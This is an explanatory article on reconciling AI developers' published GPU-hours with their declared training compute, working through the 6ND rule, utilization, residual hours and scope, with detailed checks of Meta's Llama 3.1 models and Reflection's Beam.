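# Checking AI developers' published GPU-hours against their published training compute

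## Two ways to count training compute, and what it means to reconcile them

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In the usual notation, 6e22 FLOP means a 6 followed by 22 zeros. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that regulators are interested in training compute because it is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities.

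The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that do many operations at once, and developers measure their use in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour, whether or not it is computing. Some developers publish the GPU-hours that a model took, some publish the FLOP, and a few publish both. Anyone who knows the chip and a little about the model can convert one figure into the other. Reconciling the two figures means converting one, comparing the result with the other, and explaining any difference.

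The same comparison appears in proposals for international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which an inspector adds up the chip time in a data centre and checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

### Counting from the model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training feeds it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction for each token. The backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

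In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product joins a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the reason: every layer has to work out how the error depends on its own parameters and also how it depends on its inputs, and each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. So 2 FLOP forward plus 4 backward gives 6, and

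training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the 6ND rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it to estimate the compute of the models they trained. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens needs 6 × 1e10 × 1e12 = 6e22 FLOP.

The rule is easy to misapply, mostly by choosing the wrong N. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only some of their component networks. For these, N has to be the number of active parameters, those that a given token passes through. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Using the total as N would overstate Beam's training compute by a factor of 21.

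A smaller ambiguity is whether N includes embeddings, the table in which the model looks up a starting set of numbers for each token. A lookup involves no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while the later Chinchilla study of the same question counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Beam's lookup table holds about 0.8 billion numbers, or 3% of its active parameters, so the choice hardly matters for a model of that size.

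Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, can matter more. 6ND misses it because the comparison multiplies tokens by tokens and involves no parameters. For a standard dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), the formula in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) puts the addition at about s/(6h), where s is the length of the training sequences in tokens and h is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention added just under 3%. The addition is larger for narrow models trained on long sequences. For the test model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which has about 7.5 billion parameters outside the embedding table and trains on sequences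 of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 29% to 6ND. Reflection puts the addition at only about 2% for Beam, where five of every six layers look back just 512 tokens and no token attends to text outside its own document.

Sources also differ in what they count as one operation. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction, which some software counts as a single operation. Chip makers count it as two when they state a chip's speed, and so does Epoch AI. A developer who mixed the conventions would be off by a factor of two.

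### Counting from the chips

The other route starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput × utilization

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak throughput is the highest rate, in FLOP per second, that the chip's maker states for a given number format. The common formats are BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, and FP8, which uses 8 and runs twice as fast. For NVIDIA's H100, the peaks are about 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8.

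A common mistake is to use the wrong peak rate. Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" rate, which assumes that the chip can skip half the entries in a grid of numbers, but ordinary training doesn't skip them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* takes NVIDIA's figure of 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, divides it by 72, and halves the result to get a dense rate of 2,500 TFLOP/s per chip. Without the halving, the calculated utilization would be half the true value.

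The hard part is determining utilization. Training runs fall well short of peak performance because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires divided by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Software calculates MFU from the model's architecture and the number of tokens processed per second, without any reading from the chip, which is why *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) describes it as a software-defined metric.

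MFU varies a lot even between capable teams. Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 54.2% when training a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100 chips. Reflection reports 21% for Beam's pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) when the run was going smoothly. These are different models on different chips, but an outsider who assumed one run's utilization for the other would be off by a factor of about 2.6.

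The formula can also be solved for utilization. Dividing a developer's declared FLOP by the product of its GPU-hours, 3,600 and the GPU's peak FLOP per second gives the implied MFU, the utilization that must hold if both published figures are right. An implied MFU of 90% would mean that something is wrong. An implied MFU of 35% is plausible, but it is only weak evidence that the figures are right, since many wrong pairs of figures would also give a plausible value.

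### What the chips do that 6ND does not count

The 6ND rule counts the arithmetic that the finished model needed. A chip record covers whatever the chips were doing.

| Activity | In 6ND | In FLOP the chips execute | In GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps that the final model keeps | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate results calculated a second time | no | yes | yes |
| Steps discarded after a crash | no | yes | yes |
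| Waiting, restarting and idling | no | no | yes |

The second row involves recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. With full recomputation, the chips repeat the whole forward pass, so they execute 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the rule's 6. Korthikanti and colleagues saw training time rise by 30–40% in their own runs. They proposed recomputing only the attention step, which saves much of the memory and adds little arithmetic (2.7% more FLOP for a model of GPT-3's size).

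Because training can involve recomputation, a second measure, hardware FLOP utilization, counts every operation the chips execute, including repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 1e25 FLOP when the chips executed 1.5e25. Ordinary full recomputation would produce a smaller gap, with the chips executing about 1.33e25, but an operator could still honestly report either figure.

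Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. When a chip fails, the run stops, reloads the last checkpoint and repeats every step since. The tokens in those steps go through the chips twice, but D includes them only once. Beam's pretraining had 103 such recoveries in 21.9 days. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and the run typically needed another 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it had fully recovered.

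### The residual

If the developer of the invented 10-billion-parameter model trained it on H100s in BF16 and reports a throughput of 400 TFLOP/s per chip, about 40% of peak, then 6e22 FLOP take 150 million GPU-seconds, or about 41,700 GPU-hours, at that rate. If the cluster's log shows 50,000 GPU-hours, the remaining 8,300 are the residual, 17% of the log. The implied MFU over the whole log is 6e22 ÷ (50,000 × 3,600 × 989e12), or about 34%. Both percentages can be correct for the same run, because the 40% describes the time when training was going well and the 34% spreads the same work over every hour in the log.

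The residual is the number of unexplained GPU-hours, and it doesn't show what caused them. Repeated cluster crashes, experiments left in the log, or undisclosed training of another model could each produce the same 8,300 GPU-hours. At 400 TFLOP/s, those hours would be enough for a further 1.2e22 FLOP.

It is also only as accurate as the throughput figure used to calculate it. If the 400 TFLOP/s included recomputed activations, with full recomputation switched on, the useful rate would be 300 TFLOP/s. The run would then need about 55,600 GPU-hours, 5,600 more than were logged. A negative residual like that usually suggests mismatched definitions, though a false declaration would produce one too.

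*Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses essentially this calculation for inspections, except that the inspector assumes a high MFU instead of trusting the developer's stated throughput. This is because a developer who secretly ran its chips faster than it admitted would have hours to spare. In the invented case, an inspector who assumed 50% would attribute 33,700 hours to the declared run and find 33% of the logged hours unexplained, even if the developer had hidden nothing. To limit such false alarms, the paper suggests basing the assumed MFU on what similar clusters have achieved and helping developers to reach it.

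The same calculation can be done with real numbers for Beam. Its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens give 3.34e24 FLOP. The run occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.23 million GPU-hours, so the implied MFU is 12.8% at the peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection uses. That is well below the 21% in the company's own summary, but most of the gap can be explained. Averaged over all the steps the chips executed, including slow restarts, the MFU was 18%. At that rate the declared work needs 2.29 million GPU-hours, which leaves a residual of 0.94 million, or 29% of the run's GPU-hours.

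Reflection also publishes the run's goodput, the share of clock time spent on steps the final model kept. It was 77%, so the other 23% of the hours went to crashes, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other work. That leaves about 6% of the hours unexplained. Rounding in the 18% figure can't explain all of it. An average over steps gives slow steps less weight than their share of clock time, which may explain part of it. The remaining gap is small for this kind of comparison, and Reflection had to disclose an unusual amount of detail for it to be narrowed this far.

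### Scope

The Beam calculation works because both figures cover only the pretraining run. A compute figure's scope is the list of activities it includes, and two figures with different scopes will differ even if both are accurate.

After pretraining Beam, Reflection trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are updated to favour what scored well. This used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. Comparing the 6ND count for pretraining with Beam's total GPU-hours would therefore leave most of those hours unaccounted for.

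Even within a reinforcement learning run, the software may report only part of the compute. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that VERL, a widely available training library, reports MFU only for updates to the model's parameters, which leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts at the tasks. Beam's campaign had between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for every GPU that was training.

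Development compute is everything used before the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released weights. It includes small-scale experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and models that are never released, and it is usually larger than the compute for the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The final runs' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big final run does.

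There is no agreed rule for which compute to count. Epoch AI advises against counting the trial runs that lead up to a model, partly because developers seldom report them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all the compute a project uses, except for pre-existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Legal definitions have their own lists of what to count. For checking a developer's figures, whether the GPU-hours and the FLOP have the same scope matters more than which scope is best.

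### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Many of the outside figures for training compute come from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how it obtains them. If a developer states the training compute, the database records that figure. If not, and the architecture and the amount of data are known, Epoch counts operations, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about utilization. When only hardware details are available, Epoch looks for utilization figures from comparable models, and it gives 30–50% as the typical range for large distributed runs. When hardware details are scarce too, it can infer compute from the model's benchmark scores.

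One of its worked examples is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI said the largest version took about 2,500 V100-days to train (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). Epoch assumed two of the four inputs, a 16-bit format (which gives a peak of 125 TFLOP/s) and 30% utilization, and estimated 8.1e21 FLOP.

Each entry has a label for its uncertainty. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that these have been 90% intervals since June 2024, so about one value in ten should fall outside its range. A Confident estimate of 6e22 FLOP therefore covers 2e22 to 1.8e23, which is too wide a range to distinguish a small model from one several times its size.

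An estimate that assumes a utilization of 30–50% normally counts as Confident, but Beam is a reason for some caution. Given only its 3.23 million pretraining GPU-hours and the chip's peak, an estimator using the standard range would get between 7.8e24 and 1.3e25 FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times the 6ND count. The top of that range falls outside the Confident band. Epoch's staff do adjust the assumed utilization when they have reason to. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on H800s, which many Chinese developers have used, because these chips match the H100's peak but have slower connections.

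Epoch applied both methods to a handful of models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the results for each model never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. The comparison predates the large MoE models, but it is a fair indication of how closely the methods can agree when neither requires much guesswork.

### Three tests

Agreement between two numbers can mean quite different things depending on where they came from.

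The easiest test is to check whether a developer's own figures agree with each other, as the Beam calculation does. This can reveal slips, mismatched scopes and wrong peak-throughput figures, and it can reveal more errors when the developer publishes more detail. It can't detect false figures that are consistent with each other. For example, a developer that reported half its actual tokens and half its actual GPU-hours would pass, because the implied MFU would be unchanged.

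Another question is whether outsiders reach the same figure. If an outsider multiplies the developer's parameter count N by its token count D and then by six, and the developer did the same, the two figures will match, but the match confirms only the arithmetic. An outside estimate is stronger evidence when some of its inputs come from elsewhere, such as a parameter count taken from publicly downloadable weights, or when the outsider committed to it before the developer disclosed anything.

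The hardest test is agreement with an independent measurement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes theoretical estimates, which multiply chip time by an assumed speed, from empirical estimates, which are based on measurements of the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case that only empirical estimates could expose, in which a developer with its own data centre claims to use 80% of its compute to serve users and 20% for training, but is using the whole site for one large training run. Measurements might come from counters built into the chips, the code the chips execute or the power they draw. Each source has its own errors, and counters and software can give different FLOP counts for the same job. Nobody has yet published an independent chip-level record of a frontier training run.

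## Llama 3.1 405B: FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization all published

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. It is a dense model, so N in the 6ND rule is the full 405 billion parameters. Meta also published the training FLOP, the number of tokens, the GPU-hours and the utilization, so an outsider can check each figure against the others.

### What Meta published

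Most of the figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model's technical paper. The GPU-hours come from the model card, a page of basic facts that Meta posted with the download.

| Figure | Published value |
|---|---|
| Declared compute | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million, on H100s |
| MFU | 38–43%, in BF16 |
| Effective training time | more than 90% of elapsed time |
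| Interruptions | 466 in a 54-day period |

The MFU range covers three configurations. With 8,192 GPUs and sequences of 8,192 tokens, each GPU did 430 TFLOP/s, or 43% of peak. With 16,384 GPUs the rate fell to 400 TFLOP/s (41%), and with sequences of 131,072 tokens it fell further to 380 TFLOP/s (38%).

The first of these drops occurred because GPUs spent more time idle relative to their computing time. Meta had split the model's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs, which pass results along like an assembly line, and some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties. Meta kept the batch, the amount of text that the model processes before each update, at 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of GPUs halved the work for each group of them. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Meta engineers, puts the idle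 time at 5% of the computing time with the larger amount of work per group and 12% with the smaller. This difference alone would cut 430 TFLOP/s to about 403, so the first two throughput figures are consistent with each other.

Chu and colleagues also report that Meta was able to turn off activation recomputation. The 400 TFLOP/s therefore can't include a second forward pass, which is a common concern with throughput figures.

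Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned maintenance or changes by Meta's staff, and 419 were unexpected. Meta still reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. If that holds for the 54 days, the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes, including any repeated training steps. The equivalent figure for Beam, the Reflection model in the previous section, is roughly 47 minutes. Meta had automated nearly all of its recovery, and its staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

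### Checking the declared FLOP

The 6ND rule gives 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 = 3.79e25 FLOP, which rounds to the declared 3.8e25. The match is so close that Meta almost certainly used the same rule. If so, the match shows only that Meta multiplied correctly. The parameter and token counts need to be checked separately.

The parameter count, N, is easy to check. Meta's paper gives the model's dimensions, including 126 layers and a width of 16,384, from which readers can calculate a total of about 405.8 billion parameters. They can also download the weights and count the parameters directly.

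Nobody outside Meta can count the training tokens, but the paper allows a rough cross-check. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them to 8 million almost immediately, and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion tokens. On that schedule, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.1 million updates. Meta set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to decline over 1.2 million updates. The two counts are 8% apart, about as close as a plan and the eventual run are likely to be. Both rely on Meta's figures, so this tests only whether those figures are consistent with each other.

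The paper also includes a second pair of values for N and D, which doesn't fit as well. Before the main run, Meta trained many small models, on budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP, to learn how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. It then extrapolated the trend to a budget of 3.8e25 FLOP and got a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.99e25 FLOP for that pair, 5% more than Meta's budget. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a budget above 3.85e25 would not round to 3.8e25.

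Meta's published formula also fails to reproduce the figure of 16.55 trillion tokens. It sets the number of tokens at 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is the budget in FLOP, which gives only 10.5 trillion for 3.8e25 FLOP. The result is very sensitive to the exponent, and 0.538 would give about the right answer, so Meta probably calculated with more digits than it printed, although 0.538 would normally round to 0.54.

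The recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens don't affect the compute count for the actual run. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens instead, reasoning that small changes in the balance between the two hardly affect performance at this scale. A reader who mistakes 16.55 trillion for the real token count will overestimate the compute by 6%.

### Converting the GPU-hours

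The GPU-hours are the more interesting test, because Meta could not have obtained them from N and D alone. At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the implied MFU is

3.8e25 ÷ (30.84e6 × 3,600 × 989e12) ≈ 34.6%

Averaged over all the published GPU-hours, throughput comes to 342 TFLOP/s per GPU. This is plausible for a large run, but it is below the 380 TFLOP/s that Meta reports for the slowest of its three configurations.

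At 400 TFLOP/s, the rate for the main configuration with 16,384 GPUs, the declared FLOP would take 26.39 million GPU-hours. That leaves a residual of 4.45 million, or 14% of the published hours. The residual would be 20% if all of training had run at 430 TFLOP/s, and 10% at 380. Meta has not published how many hours it spent in each configuration.

Downtime, the obvious explanation, could account for up to about two-thirds of the residual. Meta's 90% is a lower limit on useful time, so interruptions and restarts could have taken up to 10% of the hours, or 3.1 million. That would leave 1.4 million hours unexplained and imply an MFU during useful time of 34.6% ÷ 0.9, or 38.5%, just inside the reported range. If downtime were 5%, 2.9 million hours would remain unexplained.

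### What could fill the rest

Meta has published enough about some of the many candidates for a rough estimate. The hours in this table assume 400 TFLOP/s, or 380 for long-context training.

| Possible use of the hours | What Meta published | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions and restarts | less than 10% of elapsed time | up to 3.1 million |
| Attention, if the throughput figures include it | no separate figure | 2.4 million |
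| Long-context training | about 800 billion tokens | at least 1.4 million |
| A separate model specialised in code | 1 trillion tokens | 1.7 million |
| Post-training | six rounds | unknown |

The attention row is the least obvious. The declared 3.8e25 FLOP excludes attention because the 6ND formula does. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model includes it and gives 2.17e16 FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than 6ND. If Meta's 400 TFLOP/s also includes attention, it should be compared with a total of about 4.14e25 FLOP instead of the declared one. That total would take 28.8 million GPU-hours, 93% of the published figure. Downtime of 7% would account for the remaining hours, which is consistent with Meta's "higher than 90%" effective training time.

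The long-sequence configuration suggests that Meta included attention when it calculated throughput. At 131,072 tokens, the formula in the previous section puts attention at 133% of 6ND. If the 380 TFLOP/s excluded attention, the chips would have been doing almost 890 TFLOP/s, or 90% of their peak. Skipping the unneeded comparisons between each token and the tokens after it halves the extra work, but the chips would still have been running at 64% of peak in what is supposed to be the least efficient of the three configurations. This isn't proof, because Meta's model also skips comparisons between separate documents, which reduces the work by an amount that depends on the documents.

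In long-context training, Meta used 800 billion tokens to lengthen the text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six steps. Meta's description of when this stage took place is ambiguous. In one passage, the 15.6-trillion-token run finishes before the stage begins, which would put the 800 billion tokens outside the declared compute. In another, the stage is among the final stages of pretraining, so the tokens could be part of the 15.6 trillion. If they are extra, they add 5% to the 6ND count and would have taken 1.4 million GPU-hours, even without counting attention compute.

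A total for Llama 3.1 405B's training compute could reasonably include or exclude the code model. Meta branched it off the main run, trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and then used it to help produce training data for the released model. None of this extra training went directly into the released weights. The estimate in the table assumes that the code model also had 405 billion parameters.

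Post-training is even harder to estimate. In each of the six rounds, Meta fine-tuned the model on selected answers and on human preferences. To find good answers, it typically had the model generate 10 to 30 per prompt and kept the best, which also used GPU time. The model card defines training time as the total GPU time "required for training each model", which could cover all of this work or only pretraining. The card specifies that its token counts cover only pretraining data, but it doesn't specify this for the GPU-hours.

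Some other factors are easier to dismiss. A hundred of the scaling study's small models, each trained at the top budget of 1e22 FLOP, would have used only 2.6% as much compute as the main run. Chu and colleagues count the training of image-reading components as a phase of Llama 3's pretraining, but the model card covers text-only models, so its GPU-hours probably exclude that training. Midday heat also slowed the chips, cutting throughput by 1–2% at certain times of day, which could account for at most half a million hours.

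The first four rows of the table add up to about 8.6 million hours, nearly twice the residual, so they can't all be in the published figure at full size unless part of the run went faster than 400 TFLOP/s. Downtime plus either attention or the long-context stage would be enough to explain the residual. Meta doesn't itemize the hours, so there is no way to choose between these explanations. The gap gives little reason for suspicion because ordinary activities could account for all of it, but a million or two hours of unrelated work wouldn't be detectable either.

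### The 54 days and the 39.3 million hours

Two numbers in Meta's documents have misled readers who tried this kind of calculation.

The first is the 54 days, which Meta describes as a snapshot of the pretraining over which it counted interruptions. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* presents the snapshot as a 54-day training run. Jordan likewise wrote in a tutorial on distributed training that Meta trained the model in 54 days.

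Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days comes to 21.2 million GPU-hours, 9.6 million fewer than the model card lists. The published total equals 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, and the actual run must have lasted longer because Meta used fewer GPUs for part of it. Chu and colleagues describe a run of several months during which Meta added GPUs. Meta engineers gave a similar account in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024).

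The misreading can also be caught without another source. Doing 3.8e25 FLOP in 21.2 million GPU-hours would imply an MFU of 50%, well above the 43% that Meta reports for its best configuration. Downtime can only bring the average below the best rate, so an implied MFU above that rate means at least one input is wrong.

Jordan's tutorial also uses a 16-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the sparse rate, instead of 989, and this second mistake helps hide its error in the run's duration. At the higher peak and perfect utilization, training would take a single H100 about 609 years, or 16,000 of them 14 days. A run of 54 days would then mean a utilization of 26%, which looks unremarkable for a big cluster. With the correct peak, the same 54 days would imply 51%, and the error in the duration would be much easier to notice.

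The second number is 39.3 million GPU-hours, the model card's total for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, of which the 405B model accounts for 30.84 million. Dividing the 405B model's FLOP by the family's hours gives a utilization of 27%. A reader who did this might conclude that Meta ran its cluster badly, or that a third of the hours had gone missing, when the missing hours simply belong to the 8B and 70B models. (The correct figure, 30.84 million, is also the one that readers later set against DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million.)

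Notebookcheck's *Meta unveils biggest, smartest, royalty-free Llama 3.1 405B AI* made several of these errors. It assigned all 39.3 million GPU-hours to the 405B model, gave the pretraining time as over 54 days, and treated the extrapolation's 16.55 trillion tokens as the real training data. The GPU-hours and pretraining time are inconsistent, because using 39.3 million GPU-hours in 54 days would have required about 30,300 GPUs. Meta's whole cluster had 24,000, and this run used at most about 16,000 of them.

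Meta also made an error in the same part of the paper. It attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage must be wrong. The same error makes the share for all GPU problems 58.7% when it should be 64%. Data Center Dynamics and Notebookcheck both repeated the 30.1%. The error does not affect the compute figures.

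### Energy and emissions

The model card also gives power consumption and greenhouse gas emissions, but these aren't a second record of how long the chips ran, because Meta didn't measure the electricity. If it had, an outsider could divide the total by a typical power draw to estimate the GPU-hours without relying on Meta's count.

The model card's power and emissions figures can't independently confirm the GPU-hours. The card lists 700 W for each GPU, the H100's rated maximum, and Meta defines this figure as peak power capacity adjusted for the efficiency of the data centre. Multiplying it by 30.84 million hours gives 21.6 GWh. The card puts the 405B model's emissions at 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 0.41 tonnes per MWh. The ratio for the other two sizes is also 0.41 or 0.42, so Meta evidently multiplied each model's hours by the same constants. If Meta had overstated the hours by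 a fifth, the emissions would also be a fifth too high and the ratio would not change.

The chips probably did not draw a constant 700 W. Meta's paper describes power swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre when all the GPUs pause for a checkpoint or when a job stops and restarts. A few other developers have measured their power use.

Misreading the model card also leads to errors in energy and emissions figures. Notebookcheck estimated that training used over 11 GWh of electricity and attributed the whole Llama 3.1 family's emissions, 11,390 tonnes, to the 405B model. At 700 W per GPU, the 39.3 million GPU-hours cited in the same article would use 27.5 GWh.

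Epoch AI estimates the power draw in its database much as Meta does. It multiplies the chip's rating by the number of chips, then adds standard allowances for the rest of the server and for cooling. For 16,384 H100s, this gives about 23 MW, twice the 11.5 MW rating of the chips alone. That may be a fair estimate of the site's power needs at full load, but it is not based on meter readings and does not indicate how long the run lasted.

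### Outside figures for the same run

In its survey of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25 FLOP and labels the estimate high-precision. The note for the model in Epoch's database table, *Compute-intensive models*, gives the source as "Stated in paper" and then repeats the calculation 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion.

Almost all of this comes from Meta. An outsider can confirm the parameter count from the weights, but has to rely on Meta for the token count and the total. Epoch's database rates the model Confident, but Epoch gives that rating to any model whose developer reports the details directly, so it doesn't mean that Epoch found separate evidence for the figure.

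The compute note does not use the GPU-hours. If Epoch had estimated from the hardware, at its typical utilization of 30–50%, the published hours would have given between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP. The declared figure is within that range, towards the bottom. The method worked better here than it did for Beam, though it still relies on hours that only Meta could count.

Later technical work has also tended to reuse Meta's utilization figures. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator for machine-learning systems, uses the 38–43% MFU as a reference point for validating its predictions. It models 16,384 H100s with efficiency set to 42%, which is already within Meta's range, so a simulated result near that range would be weak evidence that Meta measured correctly. It also models the cluster with an InfiniBand network, although Meta trained the 405B model over Ethernet and used InfiniBand for the smaller models.

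The only outside estimate that doesn't start from Meta's figures for this model comes from Epoch AI's benchmark method, which fits curves relating models' scores to their training compute. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it already had and predicting that compute from the curves. With Llama 3.1 405B left out, the estimate was 2.6e25 FLOP, about a third below the declared figure. With the whole Llama 3 family left out, it was 4.6e25 FLOP, about a fifth above the declared figure.

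Those two results fall on either side of 3.8e25 FLOP, which is mildly reassuring. But the method's predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the curves depend on compute figures for other models, many of which come from those models' developers. A model can also score well for its compute because its developer had better data. The benchmark estimate would probably have revealed a declared figure ten times too high, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 3.8e25 from 3e25 FLOP, and the 14% residual in the GPU-hours is far too small to detect this way.

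## Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Llama 4: larger gaps from the same developer

Meta released two smaller Llama 3.1 models alongside the 405B, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama-3.1-8B*, the family's model card, gives 1.46 million H100-hours for the 8B, 7.0 million for the 70B, and about 15 trillion pretraining tokens for each. Meta hasn't declared FLOP for either model, so the 6ND rule has to supply the missing figure. For the 8B it gives 6 × 8.03e9 × 15e12 = 7.2e23 FLOP, and the implied MFU is

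7.2e23 ÷ (1.46e6 × 3,600 × 989e12) ≈ 14%

The figure for the 70B is 25%, compared with 34.6% for the 405B. It is lower still for two even smaller models, which Meta released in September 2024 and described in *LLaMA 3.2 1B*.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | Implied MFU (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 0.37 million | up to 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | 0.46 million | up to 11% |
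| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.03 billion | about 15 trillion | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 35% |

At the 405B's average utilization of 34.6%, the 8B model would have needed about 590,000 GPU-hours. That leaves 870,000 GPU-hours, or 60% of the published figure, unexplained. The vague token count can't explain the gap, because Meta would have had to train the 8B on about 37 trillion tokens to reach the same utilization.

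### Attention

6ND leaves out attention, which adds proportionally more compute for the narrower small models. Attention takes 12 × layers × width × sequence length FLOP per token. For the 8B, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, that is 1.29e10 FLOP, or 27% on top of 6ND. This counts every pair of tokens in a sequence, but at most about half of those comparisons are necessary, so the necessary addition is about 13% or less.

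Counting attention between all pairs of tokens raises the 8B's implied MFU from 14% to 18%, the 70B's from 25% to 29%, and the 405B's from 35% to about 37%. This reduces the ratio of the 405B's MFU to the 8B's from 2.5 to 2.1. Attention therefore explains a small part of the gap, and public data are enough to set an upper bound on its contribution.

Leaving out the 8B's input embedding table, which holds 6.5% of its parameters, brings the 18% back down to 17%.

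### Work after pretraining

If the published hours included a lot of fine-tuning or synthetic data generation, the gap would be largest for small models, because their own pretraining takes little compute. Llama 3, which Meta published in April 2024 in the same two sizes, makes it possible to test this. It was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but could handle only 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1. Meta reported 1.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 8B and 6.4 million for Llama 3 70B, and labelled both figures as pretraining.

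Those hours imply an MFU of 16% for the 8B and 28% for the 70B. Meta says the hours exclude post-training, so post-training does not explain most of the gap.

The July figures are higher by 160,000 GPU-hours for the 8B and 600,000 for the 70B. Training on longer text could account for all of this. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to lengthen the 405B's context. If it used as many for each smaller model, all at the full 128,000-token length, the 8B would have needed about 1.2e23 FLOP, counting only the necessary half of the attention computation. That would take 160,000 GPU-hours at 21% utilization. For the 70B, the same calculation gives a utilization of 35%. Both are ordinary, so the extra hours need not include any post-training, though they could.

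This comparison assumes that Meta built the July models by continuing to train the April ones, which is less certain for the 8B. Its training data ended in March 2023 for the April release and December 2023 for the July release, so Meta may have trained the July model from scratch on newer text. In that case, the extra 160,000 hours are the difference between two separate runs, but the April figure would still have the same problem.

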